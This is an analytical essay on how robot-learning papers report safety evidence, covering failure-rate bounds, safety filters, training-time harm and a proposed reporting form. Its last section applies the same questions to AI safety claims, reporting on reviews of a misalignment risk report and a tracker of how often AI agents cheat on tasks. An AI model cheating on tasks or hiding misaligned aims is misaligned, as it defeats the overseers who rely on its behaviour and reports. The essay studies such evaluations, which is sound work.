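The robot in Bahety and colleagues' paper may try 50 actions in one stage of a task before it goes back and changes its grip. If each action has a 0.6% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, about 26% of such stages will include at least one unsafe action. The paper doesn't give the total number of actions, so a reader can't convert the 0.6% rate into a count of unsafe events or calculate an interval around it.

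None of the four papers gives a confidence interval for a failure rate. The ± that Huang and colleagues print after each rate is the standard deviation of the individual yes-or-no results, though a reader could easily mistake it for a confidence interval. 20 collision-free trials out of 20 therefore appear as 1.00 ± 0.00, even though they are compatible with a true collision rate of 13.9%.

The papers also give little information about who judged the outcomes. People labelled the failures by hand in *SEVI*, and a human monitor flagged the unsafe actions for Bahety and colleagues. The Toyota researchers hid from their operators which method was running, but neither of these two papers mentions doing the same for the people judging outcomes. Huang and colleagues don't state who or what detected the collisions.

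*SEVI* and *SafeMimic* both count excessive force as a failure, but neither gives the limit in newtons. Römer and colleagues give numerical limits on the arm's kinetic energy, which depend on the body part it might hit and whether it could trap that part. For a hand, the limit is 0.265 joules if the hand is free to move and 0.014 joules if the arm could clamp it. For an eye, it is 0.001 joules, the energy of a 1 kg object moving at about 4.5 cm/s.

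### Filters with perfect records

Römer and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both report that a filter prevented every failure. The two results provide different kinds of evidence.

Huang and colleagues had a robot arm put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always in the direct path. Their safety filter, based on a control barrier function, treats the gripper and the obstacle as ellipsoids that must not touch. Policies trained on ordinary demonstrations hit the obstacle in every trial without the filter and in none with it. However, the filter pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations had not covered, and the arm often failed to finish the task. With the filter, one model completed only 5% of its trials and the other 40%. Training on more varied demonstrations raised these rates to between 65% and 90%.

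The abstract describes this as an increase in safe successes "up to 90% from 0% for nominal policies". The 0% comes from policies run without a filter, so the contribution of the new demonstrations should be measured against the filtered policies, at 5% and 40%. The gain is still large, but most of the improvement in *safety* came from the filter, as Huang and colleagues showed by switching it off. Without it, policies trained on their new demonstrations avoided collisions in only 80% or 65% of trials with familiar obstacles, depending on the type of demonstration, and in 50% or 35% with unfamiliar ones.

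The evidence for the filter is stronger than the paper makes it look. The main experiments tested the filter on two tasks with two models, three sets of demonstrations, and four kinds of obstacle placement or design. Each combination was run 20 times, for a total of 960 filtered trials without a collision. If the trials were all independent, the upper bound on the collision rate would be about 0.3%, compared with 13.9% from a single condition. They aren't fully independent, since they share an arm, a filter and probably a room, but the total is still much more informative than any single score of 20 out of 20. The theorem behind the filter covers less than these trials do, because the filter models only the end of the arm and would not stop the elbow from hitting something.

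Römer and colleagues make the stronger claim that their filter "provides formal safety guarantees in dynamic environments". They tested it on sorting blocks beside a person, taking blocks from a person's hand and feeding someone with a fork. The filter repeatedly calculates everywhere the person could move and everywhere the arm could be before it stops. If the two regions overlap, the arm may continue only if its energy is below the limit for that task. Otherwise, it brakes along its intended path. For sorting, the limit is zero, so the arm must be stationary whenever contact is possible.

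With the filter on, the arm never violated these constraints in 120 trials. Without it, every trial included a violation, and the policies were in an unsafe state 56% of the time on average. A state counted as unsafe if the calculation showed that contact was possible while the arm had too much energy. The paper doesn't count actual contacts or report measurements of their force.

The evaluation counts violations of the same constraint that the filter enforces. Zero violations therefore show that the software applied its rule correctly and fast enough, which is an achievement at 1,000 checks a second, but they don't test the assumptions behind the rule. The guarantee requires known limits on errors in measuring the person's position, on errors in following the planned path, and on how fast people move. Römer and colleagues state these requirements clearly but report no separate test of them.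 If a person's hand moved faster than the limit allows, it could hit the robot arm while the record still showed no violations.

Römer and colleagues ran the measured feeding trials on a printed picture of a face with a hole for the mouth. They then tried the system on a real person and show the result in a video, without measurements. Starting with a picture is sensible when the robot is holding a fork, but it means the feeding figures don't cover a person who can flinch or turn their head. The abstract describes all three tests as "real-world human-robot interaction tasks".

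Römer and colleagues also claim in their abstract that the filter preserves the success rate. On the real arm, the policies succeeded in 80% of trials with the filter and 79% without it. The hypothesis was that the filter would change the rate by at most five percentage points, but with 120 trials in each condition, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ten points. In simulation, the average success rate was about 70% with or without the filter, but 91% with the original controller. Römer and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to converting the policy's commands into joint movements, which their method needs for its planned paths. Adding the filter to an existing robot might therefore bring the same loss.

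### Counting harm during training

*SEVI* has some of the best evidence in the group on how much harm a physical robot does while it learns, a question many papers skip. A robot arm had to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot on a motherboard. Before each action, a neural network estimated the chance of a future violation and the uncertainty of that estimate. If either was too high, a recovery policy moved the arm back to a safer position before learning continued.

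The table gives the average and standard deviation over each method's three training sessions.

| Method | Final policy's success rate | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (SERL) | 71% | 56 ± 7 |
| Penalty for violations (SAC-C) | 70% | 37 ± 6 |
| Earlier recovery method (SQRL) | 68% | 35 ± 3 |
| *SEVI*, using estimated risk only | 66% | 32 ± 5 |
| *SEVI*, using risk and uncertainty | 83% | 15 ± 4 |

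The last three methods shared the same recovery policy and differed only in how they decided when to use it, so the improvement must come from that decision. When it used risk alone to decide, the new network did hardly better than SQRL. Nearly all of the gain came from also stepping in when the network was uncertain.

The paper gives no interval for the difference between SQRL and its full method, but the reported averages and standard deviations allow a rough calculation. The difference is 20 events per session, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 28. The effect is large enough to detect even with so few sessions.

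Fifteen events in three hours is still one every 12 minutes. The abstract matches the evidence on this point, because it claims only the lowest count among the methods tested, and the paper states that it does not guarantee zero violations.

The paper's count of unsafe events covers only the training sessions. For the 50 trials of each final policy, the paper reports successes but not unsafe events, so a factory that wanted to install the policy would not know how often it presses too hard. A failure also counts once, however long it lasts, and another is counted only if somebody resets the robot and it fails again, so leaning on the motherboard for five seconds counts the same as a brief knock.

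Preparing the method required failures too. The network learned from recorded failures, and the researchers used 50 more failed trials to set its two thresholds. The 15 events include none of these. The comparison with SQRL is still fair because its network had comparable data, but the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning favors the new method more, since SERL needs no recorded failures before it starts. A lab that plans many training sessions could use the same preparation for all of them, but a lab that trains one arm once might cause more failures in preparation than it avoids in training.

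The abstract also mentions tests under changed conditions, meaning unfamiliar objects near the slot and different cable layouts. On the physical arm, these tests measured only how well the network recognised unsafe trials. It caught 82% of them under familiar conditions and 57% under changed ones, where it still did better than the competing networks. The training sessions all used the same set-up, so they don't show how many unsafe events would occur with a different cable layout.

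The researchers raised or lowered both thresholds by 20% to check whether their results depended on the exact values. The success rate on the USB task changed by less than five percent. This check is useful, but they report only the effect on success, not on the unsafe events the thresholds exist to prevent.

Counting events per hour probably understates the new method's advantage. Late in one training session, an attempt took 7.6 seconds with the new method and 11.4 seconds with SQRL. A faster arm makes more attempts in three hours, so it has more opportunities to fail. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts, so the methods can't be compared per attempt.

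### Falls in simulation

Daneshmand and colleagues report much larger numerical improvements but claim less about physical robots. In simulation, their method had 255 times fewer training falls than standard reinforcement learning on HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), 43 times fewer on Ant (a four-legged robot), and 21 times fewer on the Unitree Go1 (a commercial robot dog). They trained on each robot ten times.

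Daneshmand and colleagues state in the abstract that the robots are simulated and that the result assumes "an already available recovery controller". In the introduction, they add that the experiments use far more practice than would be realistic on a physical robot, and that the contribution is not "a hardware-practicality claim". They also explain that nobody can guarantee safety at every step of training without prior knowledge of how the robot moves, so they aim to make falls as rare as possible. The first two pages give readers an accurate idea of what the paper shows.

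The central theorem in Daneshmand and colleagues' paper is about how the policy learns, not whether the robot falls. A recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves a region that the designer considers safe, so the training data mixes the policy's actions with the recovery controller's. Standard methods treat all of these actions as the policy's own and adjust the policy in the wrong direction. The usual correction divides by the probability that the recovery controller would have chosen each action, which doesn't work if that controller always makes the same choice in the same situation. The paper proves that a simpler correction works, which adjusts the policy using only the actions the policy chose but still counts the rewards from the whole run.

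This theorem holds even if the recovery controller is terrible and the robot falls constantly. The evidence about falls is entirely empirical, and the fall rate depends heavily on the controller. On Ant, 8.7% of the controller's interventions ended in a fall, compared with about 0.2% on HalfCheetah. Daneshmand and colleagues report the Ant figure in the abstract, which helps readers judge whether the method would suit a robot with an unreliable recovery controller.

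Standard reinforcement learning has no recovery controller, so a ratio like 255 includes the benefit of having one as well as the benefit of the new correction. Someone who already uses a recovery controller should expect a smaller improvement. The ratio also doesn't show how many falls remain. Reducing 100,000 falls by a factor of 255 leaves about 390, which would destroy most physical robots, while reducing 1,000 by the same factor leaves about four.

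The recovery controller also stays on after training, so the safety result applies to the policy and the controller together. A company that removed the controller to save computing power could no longer cite that result as evidence of safety.

### A theorem about one system and a test of another

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents a theorem about one version of its method and tests a different version on a physical car. The researchers distinguish the two versions in the main text, but they state only in an appendix that the theorem doesn't apply to the version tested on the car.

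The theorem applies to robots whose movements the software models with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a function from data along with the uncertainty of that estimate. Before learning starts, the software draws a set of random models of how the robot might move. It accepts a policy only if the policy's expected cost stays below a slightly tightened limit in every model. If at least one of these models is close enough to the real robot, the policy will also meet the original limit on the real robot.

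The guarantee therefore depends on drawing enough models. If each has a probability q of being close enough, the chance that none of M models is close enough is (1 − q)^M, the same formula as for a run of trials without a collision. The simulated experiments used 30 models. For 30 to be enough with 95% confidence, each model would need at least a 9.5% chance of being close to reality everywhere. The researchers chose 30 to match an earlier method, so that both would need similar computing power, and not to meet the theorem's requirement, which they argue is very conservative.

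The main simulations depart from the theorem in two other ways. They draw a new random variation at each time step instead of keeping each model fixed, which the paper notes its theory doesn't cover. They also replace the strict limit on cost with a penalty for exceeding it, which on its own would support only the weakest of the three safety levels that Brunke and colleagues distinguish. The researchers compared three ways of drawing models. Neither the theorem's version nor the one in the main experiments produced any violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. This is reassuring about drawing a new variation at each step, although all of these runs used 30 models and a penalty.

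The race car experiment departs even further from what the theorem covers. Gaussian processes (GPs) become very slow with large amounts of data, and the car needed 60 decisions a second based on 45 measurements. The researchers therefore replaced the GP with a group of neural networks and treated their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. In the appendix, they call this version an "empirical heuristic" that "does not inherit the GP theorems". That statement is exemplary and belongs in the abstract. The abstract reports the guarantee and the success on "real robotic hardware" in consecutive sentences, so a reader could easily conclude that the guarantee covers the car.

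The car's safety cost is the kinetic energy it loses in collisions with the tyres, and the limit applies to the expected total, so a car that brushes a tyre gently can still count as safe. The average cost over three training runs stayed below the limit throughout, and the car improved on its starting policy. Costs during training were higher in a comparison version that relied on the average of its cost estimates instead of requiring all of them to be acceptable. This is direct evidence that taking disagreement among the estimates into account helped, although no theorem covers the car.

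The paper by Wendl and colleagues, which comes from the same university and shares several authors, has a similar gap between theorem and test. Its method starts from a cautious policy that drives safely but slowly. At each step, the software adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the cautious policy took over after the next action. If the total exceeds the budget, the cautious policy takes over immediately. The theorem requires that the cautious policy is safe and that the software estimates its own uncertainty reliably. In the test on the car, the cautious policy came from a simulator and the uncertainty estimates came from neural networks.

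The theorem and the experiments also add up costs differently. The theorem applies a discount factor at each step, so later costs count for less. With a factor of 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts for only about 5% as much as one at the start. The experiments add up costs without this discount, which is a stricter test for the same limit but doesn't measure the quantity in the theorem.

Over five training runs, the car kept its average cost within the limit and roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward. This is good evidence that the method works on that car and that course. The abstract goes further, claiming that the experiments "validate our theoretical guarantees in practice." If the theorems are correct, only their assumptions need experimental validation. One way to test them would be to measure how often the car's real movements fell outside the range that the neural networks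 predicted. Five successful training runs test this only indirectly, because the car could have stayed within its limit even if the range was wrong, provided the cautious policy took over early enough.

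## What should a safety paper report, and what stands in the way?

A lab can work out a confidence interval for a failure rate in about a minute, yet none of the four physical-arm papers compared in the previous section reported one. Some of the information missing from safety papers takes a lot of work to collect, but much of it takes almost none, so the work involved can't fully explain the omissions.

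### Why papers leave things out

Physical trials are slow. According to Badithela and colleagues, researchers typically compare policies on only 20 to 30 trials. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one person needed three days to run about 150 trials with Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. At that pace, the 2,995 trials without a failure needed to support a failure rate below 0.1% would take about 60 days.

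Papers also have limited space. *NoTVLA* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a vision-language-action model, says in an appendix that its tables omit confidence intervals "to keep the reporting compact". Each method was tested 20 times on each of five physical tasks. The new model succeeded in 90% of trials at pressing a button, which would have read "90% (70–97)" with the interval included. It averaged 53% over the five tasks, the highest of the four methods, and the runner-up averaged 49%. The margin of error on that difference is about 12 percentage points either way, so its lead could easily be due to chance.

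Huang, Liu and colleagues are more open than most. They describe the physical tests as a "sanity check", say that each result comes from a single trained model, and state their trial counts, so readers can calculate the intervals. But readers can't recover the number of safety violations, because in most of the physical tasks a trial failed if the robot either ran out of time or broke a task-specific safety condition, and the results combine the two. The paper doesn't claim that the robot is safe, but a safety paper with trials scored this way would omit the number its readers most need.

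Researchers can also choose which results to show. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate studies of safe reinforcement learning using the original code. They found comparisons that favoured the new method in three ways:

- The safe method started from a narrower range of situations than its rivals.
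- The ordinary method had to learn what to do after a crash that no real vehicle could recover from.
- The researchers tuned their own method and left the rival at its default settings.

When Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. They also criticise papers that present a single training run, because researchers could have picked it from several. If one training run in five produces no collisions by chance, a lab that trains five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one such run, and could publish that run alone.

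Hamilton and colleagues don't say how many papers had these problems, and practice may have improved since 2022. The four reinforcement-learning papers in the previous section each repeated their training three to ten times.

Videos make selective reporting even easier. A robot that succeeds in 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of producing at least one good clip in ten tries. Rosen, Tellex and Konidaris (2020), in *Steps Towards Best Practices For Robot Videos*, took their bad examples from their own and their collaborators' work. One video shows a person stacking cups with a remotely controlled robot in a single unbroken shot, but doesn't indicate how many attempts came before it. In their checklist, they tell researchers to record every trial, upload the full recordings if possible, and state how many attempts the successful one took.

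Benchmarks add to the pressure, because a new method usually has to beat the previous best score. The 2026 audit of simulated benchmarks found that only about a fifth of the claimed records on LIBERO could be shown to be statistically significant from the published averages. On physical robots, *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) warns that unreported choices can inflate success rates. A lab might move the camera, change the lighting, tune the policy for one task or pick the best of several saved versions. These choices need not be dishonest, since a researcher who moves a lamp until the robot works may think of it as fixing the lighting.

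### What the conferences require

The main conferences put only light pressure in the other direction. Since 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has required authors to fill in a checklist. One question is whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance for the experiments behind its main claims. Authors can answer "no" and give a reason, and that answer alone doesn't lead to rejection. The checklist and appendices don't count towards the page limit, so lack of space is a weak excuse for leaving something out of the paper altogether.

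The Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) requires a section on limitations. Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS) and the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) have relied mainly on reviewers to ask for missing trial counts or intervals. These rules change from year to year, but none of the four conferences has had a specific rule for papers that call a robot safe. An author can use the word without defining a failure or saying how often somebody pressed the emergency stop.

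### What researchers have proposed

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing detailed success criteria before a test and having someone other than the person who wrote them score the runs, since a second person is more likely to notice ambiguities. The advice draws on a disagreement among three of them, who watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate while putting down the cup and finally tip it over. Two called the run a failure and the third called it a success.

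They also recommend matched starting arrangements and blind testing, as in the Toyota study. In one of their own tests, a shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements, but failed in all eight runs from the same four after somebody reorganised the lab. The team noticed that something had changed only because it had recorded the arrangements. A safety result can become outdated in the same way, even if the policy hasn't changed.

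Under their protocol, the evaluator fills in a scoring sheet during each run. For a pancake-flipping task, one question was whether the robot had collided with anything.

| Policy | Runs that completed the task | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| B | 11 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
| C | 4 of 23 | 0 of 23 |

The collision counts required no extra trials. They are too small to rank the policies, because two collisions assigned at random among the 40 runs of B and C would both land in B's runs 17% of the time. But they let a reader see that B hit something and that collisions did not cause C's poor success rate.

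The protocol covers performance in general, and a lab can follow it without measuring safety. In their sample report, on a robot that puts an energy bar on a tray, Kress-Gazit and colleagues state that collisions with other items did not count as failures. This statement keeps readers from mistaking the success rates, 13 and 14 out of 20, for evidence about collisions.

Kress-Gazit has since worked on automating some of the scoring. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) presents software that monitors a simulated robot against written requirements. One example requirement limits every contact force on the robot to 140 newtons. The software reports how far the robot stays within the limit or exceeds it, so a peak of 130 newtons scores +10 and a peak of 150 scores −10. A plain success rate would treat these runs alike if both finished the task. The tool works with nine simulators and benchmarks,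 where it can read every force directly. On a physical robot, somebody has to install and check the sensors first.

*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* comes closer to a standard for safety papers, because its reporting advice covers violations as well as repeated runs. It also explains that a single force limit is not enough, because a brief impact and a steady push can both do damage. A definition of safe contact should therefore limit the size of the force, how fast it changes, and its total effect over time. These limits may also need to differ between fragile and sturdy surfaces. Papers in this area use many measures, including constraint violations, accumulated cost, force, acceleration and speed, and the survey notes that safety benchmarks still lack a standard way to evaluate contact forces.

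Abuelsamen points out that Kress-Gazit and colleagues give no minimum number of trials, and calculates how many are needed for robot hands. About 100 physical trials are enough to estimate a single success rate to within 10 percentage points. Comparing two policies takes 57 matched pairs of trials, in which both policies start from the same arrangement. This assumes that the better policy wins, by succeeding where the other fails, in 25% of pairs and loses in 5%. That gives about 14 wins against 3, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

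Those numbers are adequate for success rates near the middle of the scale but, as the earlier calculations showed, far too low for rare events such as collisions. The protocol also has no measure of harm to people or property. It does measure how far a simulated hand sinks into the object it holds, but only to check whether the simulated grasp is physically possible.

Abuelsamen estimates that testing two policies on three tasks under the protocol would take 942 trials, or about 16 hours at one minute each, before repairs and scoring. Nobody has run the protocol yet, and none of the 12 methods he compared had published all the measurements it requires. He also found that 8 of the 63 papers with readable code gave a different value in the code than in the paper. One paper gives an object-rotation term a weight of 0.1, but its released code sets the term to zero. A safety paper should therefore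 identify the exact version of the software it tested.

### Rebuilding a test in another laboratory

Two labs can't compare failure rates if one tests on an easy shelf and the other on a hard one. Gläßer and colleagues address this with random layouts of a common IKEA shelf unit. A program fills a three-by-four grid of compartments with doors, drawers and empty spaces, and gives each layout a number called a seed. Another lab can enter the seed to get the same assembly instructions and build the same shelf. Because the program can generate a new layout just before the test, nobody can tune a robot to it in advance.

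The method also shows how to divide a limited number of trials. If a lab tests K layouts and attempts each task J times per layout, the variance of its average score is

(σ² + B/J) / K,

where σ² measures how much the true success rate varies between layouts, and B measures the randomness of individual attempts. Repeating attempts on the same shelf reduces only the second term. With enough repeats, the lab will know very precisely how the robot does on those K shelves and still know little about other shelves.

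The team tested Spot in one lab and a Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm, in another country. Over 568 trials, Spot opened 71% of doors and Stretch 18%. For drawers, the rates were 88% and 64%. Both differences were large enough to detect, but each rate comes from only six to eight layouts. Choosing different subsets of layouts could reverse the robots' ranking on drawers, with Spot at 65% on one subset and Stretch at 71% on another.

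This is good evidence that labs can compare different robots without shipping them to one place, but it doesn't yet show that strangers can rebuild each other's tests, because the same researcher set up the shared layouts in both labs. The project's website records the layouts it generates and the results that labs upload, which makes it harder to discard bad results, though the record still depends on honest reporting. The trials also measured only whether a door or drawer opened by at least 10 cm, so a robot that scratched the shelf while doing so would still have counted as successful. A lab could also count damage using the same layouts.

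### What other fields record

Companies have a legal duty to report crashes involving self-driving cars, but not those involving robot arms. Since June 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was active during the crash or shortly before it. The duty applies whoever was at fault, so a company can't leave out a crash because it blames the other driver.

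The order does not produce crash rates, because companies don't have to report how far their cars drove. NHTSA warns against using the counts to compare companies. A firm with 50 reported crashes could be safer than one with five if it drove a hundred times as far. NHTSA also narrowed the range of reportable crashes in 2025, so a later fall in the total doesn't necessarily mean cars became safer.

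Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, publishes its mileage voluntarily. In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues at the company compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers. They matched the estimates to the areas and road types where Waymo operated, and adjusted for crashes that human drivers never report to the police, since Waymo has to report even minor ones. The cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. Waymo continues to update the comparison on a public web page as its mileage grows.

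That interval is still wide after the cars drove the equivalent of more than 2,000 trips around the Earth, which fits Kalra and Paddock's warning that evidence on rare harm accumulates slowly. Waymo evaluated its own cars in the study, and its figures for human drivers rely on estimates of unreported crashes. But outsiders can check much of the work because Waymo publishes its crash data and the regulator separately publishes crash reports.

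A robot lab could copy the basic practice by counting every collision, whoever caused it, along with the hours of movement and the number of times the arm passed near a person or a fragile object. Comparing the robot with people is harder, because nobody keeps national statistics on how often people knock things over. The best substitute may be a person operating the same arm remotely on the same task.

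Counts alone can't justify a claim about rare events, so safety engineers also write safety cases. In a safety case, the developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives an argument and evidence for each. UL 4600, first published in 2020 as a standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, requires a safety case and an independent assessment. It lists many hazards and mistakes that the developer has to consider, but doesn't set a required mileage or a maximum crash rate.

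UL 4600 requires developers to keep checking the safety case after the product is in use, with measurements called safety performance indicators, each tied to a claim and given a threshold. Suppose an arm's safety case assumes that its camera locates obstacles to within 2 cm in all but one of 1,000 measurements. If the log shows larger errors in five of 1,000, the lab knows that this part of the argument has failed, even if the arm hasn't hit anything yet.

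A safety case can also end up merely justifying a decision somebody has already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that it had missed the dangers that led to the loss. He concluded that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The best protection is an independent reader with access to the raw evidence, who may be able to check more in a short paper with full records than in a long argument without them.

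### A one-page form

The form below combines these practices for a paper that calls a learned robot safe. The middle column shows the form filled in for an invented claim, "our arm is safe: no collisions in 20 hardware trials". The claim includes only the type of failure, the number of trials and the result, so the other details, such as the arm's task of moving mugs from a bench to a shelf, are invented too.

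| Entry | The invented arm | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Policy version 3, a speed limit of 0.25 m/s, and an operator with a stop button | New synthesis |
| Failure event, fixed before testing | Any contact other than gripper with mug, or mug with bench or shelf. Someone who did not write the definition scored the videos | Kress-Gazit and colleagues |
| Operating conditions | Four mugs, all used in training, on one uncluttered bench. No person within reach | Kress-Gazit and colleagues, UL 4600 |
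| Strength of the promise | Observed so far | New synthesis |
| Assumptions, and how the lab checked them | The bounds below assume independent trials. Not checked | Taekyung Kim's advice on theorems, extended here to statistics |
| Trials planned, run and excluded | 20 planned, 21 run, 1 excluded because the camera failed before the arm moved | Rosen and colleagues, extended here |
| Exposure | 10 minutes of movement, none of it near a person | Crash-rate studies, adapted here |
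| Independent units | 20 trials, 4 mugs, 1 bench, 1 training run | Abuelsamen for objects, extended here |
| Failures by severity, with an upper bound | No collisions. At most 13.9% of trials, with 95% confidence | *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* for severity; the bound is added here |
| Operator stops | 2. If both would have been collisions, the bound is 28.3% | New synthesis |
| Failures during training and preparation | Not counted | *Safety Gym*'s advice on costs during training |
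| Simulated results, reported separately | None | New synthesis |
| Task success | 15 of 20 mugs reached the shelf | Kress-Gazit and colleagues |
| Changes that would end the claim | A new policy, gripper, speed limit or workspace | UL 4600, adapted here |
| Records released | Log and video of all 21 runs | Rosen and colleagues, Kress-Gazit and colleagues |

The form's selection and combination of entries is also new, and nobody has tested it on real papers. A trial would probably show that some entries need splitting and others are ambiguous. For a paper with a theorem, the assumptions row would be the longest, because it would have to list the theorem's conditions and the evidence that each holds on the real robot.

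Once the lab fills in the form, "Our arm is safe" becomes something like "At up to 0.25 m/s, with an operator who stopped it twice, the arm handled four familiar mugs in 20 trials without a collision." This still fits easily in an abstract. The row on independent units lists only four mugs, so the lab shouldn't make claims about mugs in general. It can't rule out that up to 53% of other mugs would lead to a collision within five trials each.

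It is acceptable for a paper to report "not counted" or "not checked". The next lab then knows what to measure, and readers don't assume that a missing figure means zero.

### Three objections

Some researchers will object that the form favours rich laboratories. A small lab with one robot arm and two students can't run 3,000 trials, and may not have a second person to score the videos.

The form doesn't require a minimum number of trials, and most entries need only a log that the lab should be keeping anyway. A small lab can publish 20 trials with a bound of 13.9%, but no lab of any size should be able to publish 20 trials and imply a bound of 0.1%.

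Trials are also getting cheaper. *ArmnetBench v0.1* built test stations from simple arms, cameras and cardboard for about $360 to $480 each in parts. One operator could supervise three stations in one room, and the project collected 2,520 trials. It estimates from memory that resetting and scoring took about 10 seconds of active work per trial. At that rate, 2,995 trials would need a little over eight hours of active work, although the operator would have to be present for much longer. Cheap, lightweight arms are a poor substitute for a heavy one that could break somebody's wrist, so the cost objection remains strong for the machines that matter most.

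The team also reported its own problems in detail. A front camera was misaligned for six of the seven policies, some objects wore out, and the operators had no fixed time limit for ending a run. Reporting these problems took a few paragraphs, and it may have made the benchmark look worse than competing benchmarks that had the same problems but did not report them.

Another worry is that a standard form would make bad definitions hard to change. If every paper has to report collisions, labs will reduce collisions and ignore spills, burns and frightened bystanders. For years, for example, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often the software handed control to the human driver or the driver took over. Newspapers ranked companies by miles per "disengagement", although companies interpreted the rules differently and a cautious test driver made a company look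 worse.

The form reduces this risk because the lab defines failure itself and is asked for the supporting records. If another researcher thinks 140 newtons is too high a force limit, and the lab has released its force measurements, that researcher can recount the failures at 65 newtons without running the robot again. Mensah and Kress-Gazit's software already evaluates saved simulator runs in this way. But researchers can only recount failures from what was recorded, and nobody could tell from a log of joint positions that the coffee was too hot. Reviewers would still have to ask whether the lab chose a sensible failure event. If the field agreed on a few definitions for common tasks, results would be more comparable, but labs would have somewhat less flexibility.

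The objection about easy conditions is the hardest to answer. A lab that tests a slow arm on an empty bench will complete the form and report no failures, while one that tests in a cluttered kitchen will report several. A hurried reader may conclude that the first robot is safer.

Stating the test conditions and the amount of exposure helps readers notice when none of the testing took place near a person. Reporting task success shows whether a robot stayed safe by doing very little. For tasks that many labs study, an outside service could draw the layouts at random, as Gläßer and colleagues do with their shelves, so that labs don't choose their own. But someone would still have to decide which layouts the service can draw, and good results on a set without people or hot liquids would not show that a robot is safe around either. A lab can also have a good reason to choose easy conditions,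 since testing an unproven arm next to a toddler would be indefensible. Labs should be able to make narrow claims without readers, companies or press officers broadening them.

All three replies depend on other labs using the form too. A lab that reports two operator stops will look less safe than a rival that had ten and mentioned none. Abuelsamen argues similarly that reviewers would have to prefer 57 matched trials on one task to 20 unmatched trials on each of five, and he finds no sign that they do. An individual author therefore has little reason to adopt the form first. A conference could remove the disadvantage by requiring the form from every paper with "safe" in its title or abstract and excluding it from the page limit, as NeurIPS does with its checklist. Some authors would then avoid the word, which would make the abstract more accurate in many cases.

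## What do robotics' habits suggest for reading safety claims about other AI systems?

A reader can ask the same questions about a language model's safety claim as about a robot arm's: which system it covers, what counts as a failure, what conditions it applies under, how strong the promise is, and what evidence supports it. Four documents from 2026 show how well this works.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examine a claim by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They wrote it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A misaligned model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, includes how often AI agents cheat. Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps, for example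 by typing commands into a computer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training Claude to behave well. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused.

| Document | System | Failure event | Conditions | Promise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
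| Jurkovic and colleagues | Anthropic's models as of July 2026, with its monitoring and security | Catastrophic harm from misalignment | Use inside and outside the company | The risk is "low" | A written argument that draws on tests and past experience |
| Gray Swan | 20 models working as agents | Cheating on a task | 25 test scenarios | Observed so far | Test runs |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Older Claude models after different kinds of training | Misbehaviour by the model | Fictional dilemmas and separate audits | Observed so far | Scores after each kind of training |
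| Hong and colleagues | Novices with AI models from mid-2025 | AI help enables more novices to finish the tasks | A real laboratory | No significant difference | A randomised trial with 153 people |

### Low risk because of low ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its overall conclusion with eight smaller claims, much like a safety case. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and another is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others concern how far the company's safeguards would limit any harm.

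Jurkovic and colleagues also thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because safeguards or training would have prevented one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A robot arm too weak to break a finger is safe whatever its controller does, but only until somebody fits a stronger motor. AI companies release more capable models every few months, so a safety verdict that depends on a model's weakness needs fresh support each time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) cites the "limited capabilities" of Claude Opus 4 in accepting an earlier low-risk verdict. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different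 danger, that AI could automate research. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A claim of "low" risk is also hard to test, because without a number nobody can calculate how many months without an incident would support it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside evaluators to publish much more of the evidence behind their conclusions.

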